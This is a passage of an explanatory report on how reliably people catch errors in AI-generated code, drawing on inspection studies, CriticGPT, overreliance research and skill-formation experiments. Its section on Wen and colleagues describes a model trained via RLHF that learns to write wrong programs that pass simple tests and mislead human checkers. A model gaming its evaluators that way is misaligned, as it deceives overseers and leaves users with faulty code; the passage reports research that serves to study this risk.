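| Doesn't know it, misses more errors and rejects more good code | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20% |

Reading reduces the share of faulty functions only if *h* is greater than *f*. The last reader rejects 30 functions, but the remaining 70 are no more reliable than the original 100.

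Many older studies count errors instead of faulty pieces of code, which makes reading look more effective. Someone who finds three of the four errors in a program has caught 75% of them, but the program will still be faulty after the repairs.

### Inspections of human-written code

Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described how IBM organised reading as a formal inspection. About four people took part: the designer, the programmer, a tester and a moderator, who usually came from another project. Each studied the material alone before they met. At the meeting, one of them explained the program in their own words, covering every piece of logic and every branch. The team noted errors but left the repairs for later. Fagan advised limiting meetings to two hours, because most teams became less effective beyond that.

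He measured what percentage of the errors in a product an inspection found. At the insurance company Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Early testing found 8 more per thousand, and neither acceptance testing nor six months of use found any others. So the inspections found 38 of 46, or 82%.

This figure combines two inspections, one of the design and one of the finished code. In another project, the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors, so each alone found a smaller share. The true rates could also be lower, since the counts leave out any errors that nobody found.

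Fagan's sample report lists a routine that ran one time too few, a calculation that used the wrong variable, and a design that didn't allow for a full stop in a surname. A careful reader who knew the language could find the first two by tracing the code, but would need to know that the data might include a name like "St. John" to find the third.

Some later researchers trained inspectors to understand code rather than to follow the inspection procedure. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that this led to 90% fewer errors after release than Fagan's approach. The account is second-hand and the effect is surprisingly large, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figure.

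### Reading compared with testing

Reading can find more errors than running the program, at least when experienced people do it methodically. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) reports a study of 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. The professionals were mathematicians, physicists and engineers who wrote software for satellite ground support and had ten years' experience on average. The study used four programs with a total of 34 faults. Each person checked three of the programs, using a different technique for each.

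For code reading, they worked out what each small part of the program did without running it, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification. For functional testing, they used the specification to choose inputs, ran the program and looked for wrong results. For structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once.

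The professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than the average for the two kinds of testing, a difference of 16 percentage points. They found about 0.7 more per program by reading than by functional testing alone, even though they mainly used functional testing at work and the programs had no comments. One reason may be that reading can reveal faults that none of the chosen test inputs trigger.

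The students' results were less favourable to reading. In one group, reading and functional testing did equally well, and in the other, no technique was clearly better. When other researchers repeated the comparison with inexperienced programmers, reading was about as effective as testing, but functional testing was more efficient.

Basili and Selby also found that people estimated the share of faults they had caught most accurately after reading and least accurately after functional testing. This is more encouraging than the survey results on scientists' confidence, but these readers built their own account of the program and checked it against a written specification, which is much more demanding than scanning a diff. They all knew the programming language, so the experiment didn't test how well the method works on unfamiliar constructs.

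### Readers find more of what they look for

In a study published in 2013, 30 hired developers reviewed the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven.

Readers miss some errors because they are looking for something else. *Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which about 150 people reviewed code containing two vulnerabilities. Some received no special instructions, while the others were asked to focus on security, in some cases with a checklist.

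| Reviewers | Found the first vulnerability | Found the second vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 3% | 21% |
| Security instructions | About 46% | 62% |

The 3% is probably one person out of about 33, so it is a rough estimate, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. One participant admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security".

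Many of the reviewers without instructions could presumably have found the vulnerabilities if they had been looking for them. Not looking for an error is a different problem from not knowing a function, but the two can occur together. Someone who doesn't know that `merge` can drop patients has no particular reason to check for missing patients. Even among reviewers who received instructions, more than half missed the first vulnerability.

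*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Beller and colleagues that most changes resulting from code review make the code easier to maintain, for example by improving its structure or documentation. Only a minority affect what the program does. We can't work out from this what share of functional errors reviewers catch, because we don't know how many they missed. But a long list of review comments is weak evidence that somebody checked whether the program gives the right answers.

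### Does an AI label make people read more carefully?

Khojah and colleagues tested whether people read code differently when they think a model wrote it. They recruited 32 practitioners, with an average of seven years' industry experience, from 20 software organisations. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Two of the files had certain sections labelled as generated by an AI tool called CodeForgeAI.

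The tool didn't exist, and people had written all of the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot came out. The researchers shortened the code and added faults. They labelled each section for some participants and not for others, so they could compare how people read the same code with and without the label.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for short, simple sections but about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex section of 25 lines. The distance their eyes jumped between stops hardly changed. Shorter jumps usually mean closer reading, so the researchers concluded that people spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly, although many participants had said that they read it more thoroughly.

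I think this conclusion is a little too strong. Someone reading thoroughly, by tracing a loop with concrete values, may make jumps of the usual length but spend longer at each stop. But some of the extra time may have been spent on the label, which included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt to understand the code or to check whether the code matched it.

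The researchers didn't count the faults people found, though a count would have helped to settle how many errors reading catches. One function for converting Celsius to kelvin had a comment that said Fahrenheit and a condition that could never affect the result, but we don't know how many people noticed either fault.

The interviews suggest that a label can change how people react to unusual code. One game developer said that there was probably a reason for strangely complex code if a person had written it, but that strange code from an AI looked suspicious. This suspicion might help a reader catch an error in an unfamiliar idiom, but it could also lead them to reject a correct one, so both *h* and *f* could rise.

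In an older experiment, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how well 28 people, mostly students, dealt with real GitHub Copilot errors in three Java projects. The researchers had deliberately chosen prompts that made Copilot go wrong. In a zoo management program, for example, it gave lions feathers instead of fur.

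Half of the participants knew that Copilot had written the code, and they fixed 58% of the bugs on average, compared with 45% for the other half. The difference was only just statistically significant. The first group also searched more and reported a higher mental workload. In the second group, 11 of the 14 people said they hadn't realised that the code was AI-generated.

These percentages don't show how many bugs people catch by reading alone. Participants could run the code, use a debugger and ask Copilot for help. Those tools made the task easier, but participants also had to repair each bug, not just notice it. Only three had never programmed in Java, too few to show how much knowing the language helped.

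### Experiments with errors in generated code

OpenAI used people's ratings of ChatGPT's answers to train the model, so it had reason to find out how well people check generated code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors added subtle bugs to Python code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors then reviewed the code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult manuals.

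The contractors still caught far fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT did when it reviewed the same code. CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained specifically to write critiques, did better than ChatGPT. The researchers noted that some people could surely outperform the models, but these contractors were representative of the ones OpenAI used.

McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why. They thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments. The second was that some contractors lacked necessary knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and the third was that some bugs were hard to spot. This is some of the most direct evidence that unfamiliar libraries lead people to miss errors in generated code. But it is the researchers' judgement, and they didn't compare contractors who knew a library with those who didn't.

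The added bugs were also harder to find than the natural ones in the study. The contractors who added them were told to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. A person had already caught the natural bugs, so they were probably easier to find than average. The detection rate for ChatGPT's errors in general may have been between the rates for these two groups.

A familiar function can also hide an error. In one task, ChatGPT had to write code that opened files only if they were in the folder `/safedir`. Its check amounted to this:

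`path.startswith("/safedir")`

Most Python programmers know that `startswith` checks how a piece of text begins. Code that uses it to restrict access to files in `/safedir` would also open `/safedir_private/passwords.txt`, which is in a different folder but begins with the same text. CriticGPT caught this error and recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which finds the leading folders that two paths share. Many readers would have to look that function up, so they might find the faulty version more reassuring than the safer one.

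The models caught more bugs than people did, but they also reported trivial or imaginary problems much more often. Contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments and edited them caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

A model may also learn to make errors that people find hard to catch. Companies often train models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that get higher ratings. If the raters can't tell good code from bad, training may reward code that only looks right.

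Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on difficult programming problems. They had too few human ratings to train on, so they first watched how people judged programs. People often relied on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded a small model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval.

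Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs the students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Detection rate | 70.4% | 52.1% |
| All judgements that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The first two rows cover problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The paper calls accepting a wrong program a "false positive", but this report calls it a missed error.

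The training hardly improved the model's accuracy, yet the students approved its programs more often. They didn't become less careful, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The wrong programs had become harder to check. They had more complicated branches and fewer helper functions, which break a program into named parts. They also had fewer of the common mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, and the model had learned to pass simple tests. One faulty program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's answer to the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

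The experiment doesn't show that current assistants have the same problem, because the model was small even for 2024, there were only ten students, and the reward was a crude substitute for human approval. When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct, it gave more correct answers and misled people much less often when it was wrong. The experiment does show that readers can catch a smaller share of errors because the code has changed, even if they are as skilled and careful as before.

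Readers in both experiments could run the code, so their detection rates might have been lower if they had relied on reading alone.

### What newer work on AI reviewers adds

More recently, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested how well AI systems review code, using bugs from real pull requests. The top five findings from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had identified before merging the code, and 64.2% of those identified only afterwards. Many of the bugs that human reviewers missed could therefore have been found at the time.

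These results don't give a detection rate for people. The paper says people and AI reviewers together could catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is the average of 100% and 64.2%. The calculation seems to count people as catching every bug found before merging and none of those found later. By that method, people alone would always score 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, however well they had read the code. Bugs that nobody has found yet are missing from both groups.

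None of the experiments in this section compares how many real AI errors people catch in familiar and unfamiliar code. The fall in *h* from 0.6 to 0.3 in the illustrative example is therefore an assumption. Unfamiliar code very probably lowers the detection rate, but these studies don't show by how much.

### When errors become rarer

As models improve and agents test their own work, less of the code that people read will be faulty, but the remaining errors may be harder to find. Suppose again that 20 of 100 functions are faulty. Fifteen crash as soon as somebody runs them, and the other five run normally but give wrong answers. A reader catches 12 of the 15 that crash but only one of the other five, an overall detection rate of 65%.

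Now suppose a coding agent runs the functions first and correctly repairs the 15 that crash. Only the five difficult errors remain, so the detection rate falls to 20%, even though the reader is just as good as before. If the false alarm rate is still 10%, the faulty share of accepted code also falls, from about 9% to 4.5%.

But the share of the reader's objections that are right also falls, from 13 of 21 before the agent's repairs to only about one in ten afterwards. That could easily persuade someone to stop objecting to code that looks odd.

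Readers may also be looking for the wrong errors. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues often looked for common mistakes first, and Fagan's inspectors used checklists based on errors that had been common in the past. Both approaches work well while the same errors keep occurring, but they can become outdated when a new model stops making those errors.

Rarer errors aren't necessarily subtler, however. If a model writes technically sound code that doesn't do what the user wanted, the user may still notice quickly. The teacher who asked for the three best scores might see a tie in the results and realise that the code should have counted each score only once. Errors that depend on an unfamiliar default are more likely to remain hard to spot.

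## From not understanding code to overrelying on it

Suppose a scientist has a temperature record with gaps. The temperature was 10 degrees at hour 0 and 18 degrees at hour 4, but the reading for hour 1 is missing. An AI assistant suggests filling the gaps with `temps.interpolate()`, a pandas function the scientist has never used. If the temperature rose steadily, it was 12 degrees at hour 1, a quarter of the way through. But by default the function ignores the times and treats the readings as evenly spaced, so it fills in 14. Adding `method="index"` would give 12 if the hours are the row labels.

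Whether the scientist finds this out depends on what they do when they reach the unfamiliar word.

### Five responses to an unfamiliar function

The costs in this table are rough guesses.

| Response | Cost | What it can reveal here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation | Several minutes | That the default ignores the times | Whether that matters for this data |
| Run a small test | A few minutes | The wrong value, if the test has uneven times | The problem, if the times are even |
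| Ask a model to explain | Under a minute | What the function is for, and perhaps the default | Any mistake that the explanation repeats |
| Guess from the name | Seconds | A function that plainly does the wrong job | The default |
| Pass over it | Nothing at first | Nothing, unless a later result looks odd | Almost everything |

The pandas documentation mentions the default in a list of possible methods, so a reader who stops after the first sentence won't see it. Documentation can also reveal problems that an ordinary test can't. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people security-related programming tasks, one of which was to sign a message digitally. The AI assistant often used libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure. One participant worked out from an error message which library was missing, imported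 it, confirmed that the code worked and submitted it, even though it wasn't secure.

A small test shows what the function does in the reader's own version of the library, but choosing the input is difficult. The obvious test here is to enter 10, a missing value and 18, without any times. The function returns 14, which is correct for evenly spaced readings, so the scientist would be reassured.

Guessing what a function does from its name works better than it might seem, because most names are accurate. For example, `interpolate` does estimate missing values from known ones, though the name doesn't indicate how.

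Skipping over a detail can also lead to a less obvious mistake. Another participant in the same experiment got code that encrypted a message and created an authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect tampering. The code didn't return the tag, so the participant assumed it was unnecessary. They inferred the task's requirements from the code when they should have checked the code against the task.

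### When an explanation is circular

Suppose the scientist asks the assistant what `interpolate` does, and it replies that the function estimates a missing reading from the times and values of the neighbouring readings. The scientist hoped for this answer, but the assistant may be repeating its own mistake, as in the circular checks that O'Brien described. If it would give the same answer whether the code was right or wrong, the answer can't help the scientist tell which it is.

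The formula for accepted errors in the previous section shows how much this matters. Say that 10% of such lines are wrong, and that asking for an explanation exposes 20% of the wrong ones and casts doubt on 5% of the right ones. Of the lines the reader then accepts, 8.6% are still wrong. A well-chosen test that exposes 90% of the wrong lines and never rejects a right one would bring this down to 1.1%. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

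An explanation is more useful when it makes a claim that the reader can check without the model. "This handles missing data appropriately" is too vague to check, but if the explanation is "This will fill in 12 degrees" and the program then prints 14, the scientist has found the problem without knowing any pandas. It therefore helps to ask the model what the code will return for a particular input, or which setting controls the behaviour, and then run the code or look up the setting.

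A second model may not make the same mistake as the first, but models learn from much of the same public code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025) reports that AI explanations generally cover most of the code but sometimes include inaccuracies. A reader who needs the explanation is poorly equipped to spot them. An accurate explanation can also leave out the detail that matters. For example, "fills in missing values between known readings" correctly describes `interpolate` but doesn't help here.

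### Why people skip checks they could make

Some people know how to check a function and still don't. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from being right, though not necessarily consciously. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accepted. This measure leaves out anyone who accepted a right answer without checking it properly.

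In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

People accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where the answers were easy to check. The highlighted route made no clear difference in either size, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium-sized mazes. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, where finding the way without it took a lot of effort.

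The form of the explanation mattered too. A written list of directions ("left, left, up") was no more helpful than no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they got right.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations by asking them to choose between 100 credits without an explanation and a smaller reward with one. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

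A model's explanation of a long program resembles the written directions, because the reader has to match each sentence to a line of code. If the comparison holds, long explanations may do little to reduce overreliance.

But anyone who looks at a maze can see a route going through a wall, whereas a newcomer to pandas can stare at `temps.interpolate()` and see nothing wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also acknowledge that they deliberately used "perfect" explanations and that the stakes were low. Their results are good evidence that effort and reward affect how much people check, but weaker evidence about people who lack the knowledge to check.

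### When a check is worth the time

The same reasoning gives a simple rule. A check is worth making if:

`cost of the check < p × h × L`

As before, *p* is the chance that the code is wrong and *h* is the chance that the check finds the error. *L* is the loss that finding it would prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an error, reading the code would find it 80% of the time, and missing it would waste 120 minutes later. Reading then saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 120 = 9.6 minutes on average, so spending five minutes reading the code is worthwhile.

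If the code is unfamiliar, reading might find the error only 30% of the time and take twice as long. The average saving then falls to 3.6 minutes and the reading time rises to 10 minutes. The table adds some variations, with times in minutes.

| Situation | *p* | *h* | *L* | Average saving | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading familiar code | 0.1 | 0.8 | 120 | 9.6 | 5 | Yes |
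| Reading unfamiliar code | 0.1 | 0.3 | 120 | 3.6 | 10 | No |
| The same, with errors twice as likely | 0.2 | 0.3 | 120 | 7.2 | 10 | No |
| The same, with a ten-hour loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 600 | 18 | 10 | Yes |
| Testing unfamiliar code instead | 0.1 | 0.6 | 120 | 7.2 | 4 | Yes |

So it may be sensible for someone not to read unfamiliar code. They would still be overrelying on it if they accepted it without a quick test that was worth the time. With these numbers, reading the unfamiliar code is worthwhile only if a missed error would lose them more than about five and a half hours.

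The rule leaves out false alarms and the time needed to fix an error. It also assumes the reader knows the numbers, which they usually don't. Someone who believes only 2% of the code is wrong will expect to save 1.9 minutes by reading the familiar code, and will skip a check they should have made.

An error may also waste somebody else's time. Suppose it would take up 30 minutes of the reader's time and 90 minutes of a colleague's. A five-minute check would save the reader only 2.4 minutes on average, so they have a reason to skip it, even though it would save the two of them a net 4.6 minutes.

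### Feeling that you understand

Readers may also underestimate the chance of an error because they think they understand the code. This mistake is closely related to what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

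One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A programmer could easily make the same mistake with a library function. Somebody who knows that `interpolate` fills gaps may feel that they understand it until they try to explain what it does with unevenly spaced times.

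AI could make the illusion worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people seem particularly likely to overestimate their understanding of something that somebody has just explained to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

Spinellis applies the illusion to code review in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* and adds two problems. The first is that people take ease of reading as a sign of understanding. Models produce likely sequences of tokens, so faulty generated code tends to look plausible, and a reviewer who reads it easily may think they understand it.

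The second is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's answer over contrary evidence or one's own checking. It can lead people to accept something wrong, such as a duplicated routine, or to overlook something missing, such as error handling. Missing code is especially hard to notice when reading line by line, because no line marks the omission.

This argument is plausible, but most of it rests on analogy. Rozenblit and Keil asked people about household objects, and the research on automation bias that Spinellis cites covers fields other than programming. Programmers also get feedback that people rarely get about objects such as zips. A program often crashes when they have misunderstood it, but the silent defaults described earlier don't cause a crash.

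The closest evidence from code fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Developers in the study by Oliveira and colleagues were roughly as confident about hazardous functions as about harmless ones, and the scientists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues were hardly more confident when they reported more checks.

Spinellis also expects junior programmers to be at greater risk because of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. Researchers still dispute how much of that effect is a statistical artefact. *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025), a survey of 105 developers, did find that self-ratings differed by experience. None of the students rated themselves as advanced at writing secure code without AI, but 23% did with it. Among people with more than ten years' experience, the share fell from 70% without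 AI to 10% with it.

Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that junior developers may be overestimating themselves. But nobody tested the code the students wrote, and they could be right, since an assistant may well be better at security than they are.

### Security and confidence in an early experiment

Perry and colleagues did examine people's code, and asked how secure they thought it was. Of their 47 participants, two thirds of them undergraduates, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, a model from before ChatGPT. The other 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web. The researchers counted these shares of the answers as fully secure:

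| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text in Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message in Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open only files in one folder in Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database in JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Put commas in a large number in C | 21% | 14% |

For the folder task, the assistant often wrote code that checked only the start of the path, the same mistake CriticGPT caught in ChatGPT's code. The path `/safedir/../passwords.txt` passes this check, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the file is outside `/safedir`. People who got this right usually already knew to work out the file's real location before checking it, or learned this by searching the web.

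On every task, participants with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Some of their reasons reflected gaps in their own knowledge. One participant, who was very weak at JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did". Another trusted the assistant because "it used library functions", even though a poor choice of library was the most common problem in the signing task.

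Security experience seems to have made people more selective. In the database task, participants without it copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their programs, while those with it copied 7%.

The case against the assistant is weaker than these figures suggest. The group without AI was so small that 21% of it is just three people. When the researchers combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in experience, the effect of AI on security was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) also cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people who wrote C with AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs than people who wrote it without them.

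The experiment shows that people can feel safer with an assistant while producing less secure code, and that they may trust it most when working in the language they know least. Because Codex is now several generations out of date, the experiment can't show how secure people's code is with a current assistant.

### Confidence outside programming

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, found a similar link between trust and checking in office work. The 319 respondents, who used AI at work every week, described 936 tasks. They said they had thought critically about 59% of them, for example by checking the AI's output against another source.

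Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds that they reported thinking critically. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task raised those odds by about 30%, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output raised them by about 36%.

Their reasons fit the cost-benefit account. Forty-four people mentioned a lack of time, including a salesperson with a daily quota. Fifty-eight said they had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know enough about the subject. A higher reward for accuracy wouldn't help the second group much unless they could also learn the subject or find someone who knew it.

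The survey doesn't show that confidence in AI causes people to check less. Participants may have been confident because the AI was good at those tasks, in which case less checking was reasonable. Lee and colleagues also relied on self-reports, and fewer than a fifth of participants worked in computing or mathematics.

### Whether people learn what they need for reading

If people rely on AI for code they don't understand, they may not learn enough to read the next piece. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a library for programs that do other work while they wait for something, such as a server's reply.

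In a trial run by Anthropic, participants had up to 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other didn't. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they knew was coming. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group. Anthropic describes the AI group's score as 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score.

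The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is worrying because people need this skill to find errors in generated code. The group without AI had run into more errors while programming, and the researchers suspect that the group learned from fixing them.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
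|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| They asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| They relied on it to debug or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| It wrote code, then they asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| They asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| They asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

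Only two people generated code first and asked questions afterwards, which is too few to conclude that everyone should work that way. People also chose their own approach, and those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The comparison between the two main groups is much stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. But the quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

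Other experiments suggest smaller effects. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java program by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both. On average, people found 11% more of the errors in the program they had written by hand, and worked 20% faster on it. The researchers hadn't told them beforehand that they would have to look for errors, so nobody had a special reason to study the generated code. People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

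Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found no measurable loss of understanding. Their 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar program of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but understood the program no better. Everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour in the same program, and that experience might have raised their later scores and hidden some loss of understanding. Compared with the others, students who understood more went back 4.7 times as often to look at code after writing it, though this may be a result of their understanding as much as a cause.

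Coding agents may leave people with less understanding than chatbots do. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites. Students who used an agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

The cost of asking for help may also matter. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Puzzles are only an analogy for programming, and the people who asked may have done worse because they were already struggling.

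These results suggest that a vicious circle is possible, in which people delegate code they can't read, learn little from it, and have to delegate again. But nobody has followed programmers long enough to show that this happens. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about learning in general. Experiments often find that AI improves immediate performance while people's unaided ability stays the same or falls, but this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

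### When partial understanding is enough

Programmers have always relied on code they don't understand. Hardly anyone who calls `statistics.median` reads the code inside it, and software would be almost impossible to write if programmers had to read all the code they call. It would be odd to demand more of generated code just because a model wrote it.

The comparison is partly right, but people have better reasons to trust a popular library than a new piece of generated code. Thousands of people have used the library, reported its bugs and described its behaviour, while the generated code may have had no users before today. When the generated code calls a library function, the reader can reasonably trust that function to work as documented. But the library's reputation isn't evidence that the model chose the right function or settings. In the temperature example, pandas did exactly what its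 documentation describes.

Understanding is also less important when the result is easy to check. A reader doesn't need to follow a sorting program to confirm that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Similarly, they can check the solution to a set of equations by putting it back into the equations. One scientist surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues used a function based on difficult mathematics that they saw no need to understand fully. The scientist built tests and confirmed that the function returned the expected results. This approach is sound if the tests cover the cases that matter, and it is probably safer than reading mathematics the scientist couldn't follow.

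Accepting code without checking it is sometimes reasonable. If there is a 10% chance of an error that would waste 120 minutes, accepting the code loses 12 minutes on average, which is worthwhile if the assistant has saved an hour. If the error would waste ten hours, the average loss is an hour, which cancels out the time saved.

The scientist with the missing temperatures could check the code without learning how `interpolate` works. They could delete a few known readings, let the function fill them in, and compare the results with the real values. If the deleted readings come from periods when the readings were unevenly spaced and the temperature was changing, the estimates should be noticeably off, and the scientist will know to look at the settings.

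## Ways to make generated code easier to read and check

A scientist who doesn't recognise `temps.interpolate()` can learn about it, but software could also help. An assistant could write plainer code, explain each piece beside the line it belongs to, mark the lines most likely to be wrong, or show what the code does to real data. Researchers have built tools for all of these. Most of the tools used models from 2022 to 2024, so their code and explanations are out of date, but their ways of presenting them may still be useful.

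A tool can help people understand code, or feel more confident about it, without helping them catch more errors. Several of the experiments measured only understanding.

### Asking for plainer code

Someone who can read loops but not comprehensions can simply ask the assistant for loops. They can also ask it to write out every setting that affects the result, including the defaults. The line that dropped patients with no visits would then become:

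`combined = patients.merge(visits, on="id", how="inner")`

This does the same thing as the shorter line, but a doctor who has never seen `how="inner"` now has something to look up. That won't always be enough. The temperature line written out in full is `temps.interpolate(method="linear")`. In pandas, the "linear" method ignores the times and treats the readings as equally spaced, but a scientist who wants a straight line between readings will probably assume from the name that it is the right one.

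In *GazeCopilot*, Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025) tested how much the wording of a request for more readable code matters. They gave 25 people three deliberately messy Java programs with meaningless names, few comments and deeply nested conditions. Each person read a program, answered two questions about it, had GitHub Copilot rewrite it, and answered the same questions again.

For one program, people wrote their own request to Copilot. For another, an eye tracker recorded how they read the messy code. Software then turned signs of difficulty, such as long pauses or widened pupils, into a description for Copilot that ended with "Improve the code." For the remaining program, Copilot received a fixed request describing a reader who showed every sign of difficulty.

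| Request to Copilot | Average gain in comprehension score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 0.56 |
| Fixed | 1.32 |
| Based on eye movements | 1.44 |

Elfares and colleagues conclude that the eye-movement data made the code easier to understand, because people scored significantly higher after rewrites that used the data than after either of the other kinds. But the fixed request produced most of the gain without an eye tracker, and the gap between 1.32 and 1.44 comes to three points across all 25 people. The gap between the fixed request and people's own requests was much larger but not statistically significant, possibly in part because the tests compared final scores, not gains. Two experienced developers rated the participants' own requests as middling, so much of the benefit may come from a better-worded request.

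People felt more confident after every kind of rewriting, but the kind they understood best didn't raise their confidence measurably more than the others. They answered questions about the program's output and purpose, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found more errors in the rewritten code.

### Rewriting idioms by rule

A model that rewrites code can introduce a new mistake. *Comprehensive Analysis of Programming Language Idioms and Their Application to Software Quality* (Zhang, 2024) describes a tool called DeIdiom that avoids this risk by using fixed rules to turn nine Python idioms into ordinary code that a Java programmer could understand.

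One of the nine is the chained comparison. `0 <= score <= 100` is a harmless example, which checks that a score is at least 0 and at most 100. Zhang found a less harmless one in a real program:

`type(destpair) in (list, tuple) == False`

The programmer wanted to check that `destpair` was neither a list nor a tuple, which is a list that can't change. DeIdiom's rules rewrite the condition in three steps:

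1. Pick out the items in the comparison, which are `type(destpair)`, `(list, tuple)` and `False`.
2. Compare each item with the next one, using the original operators. This gives `type(destpair) in (list, tuple)` and `(list, tuple) == False`.
3. Join the comparisons with `and`.

The result is `type(destpair) in (list, tuple) and (list, tuple) == False`. The second half compares a pair of types with `False`, and these are never equal, so the whole condition is always false. The error is easy to miss in the original line because it reads almost like English, but in the longer version the second comparison looks obviously wrong.

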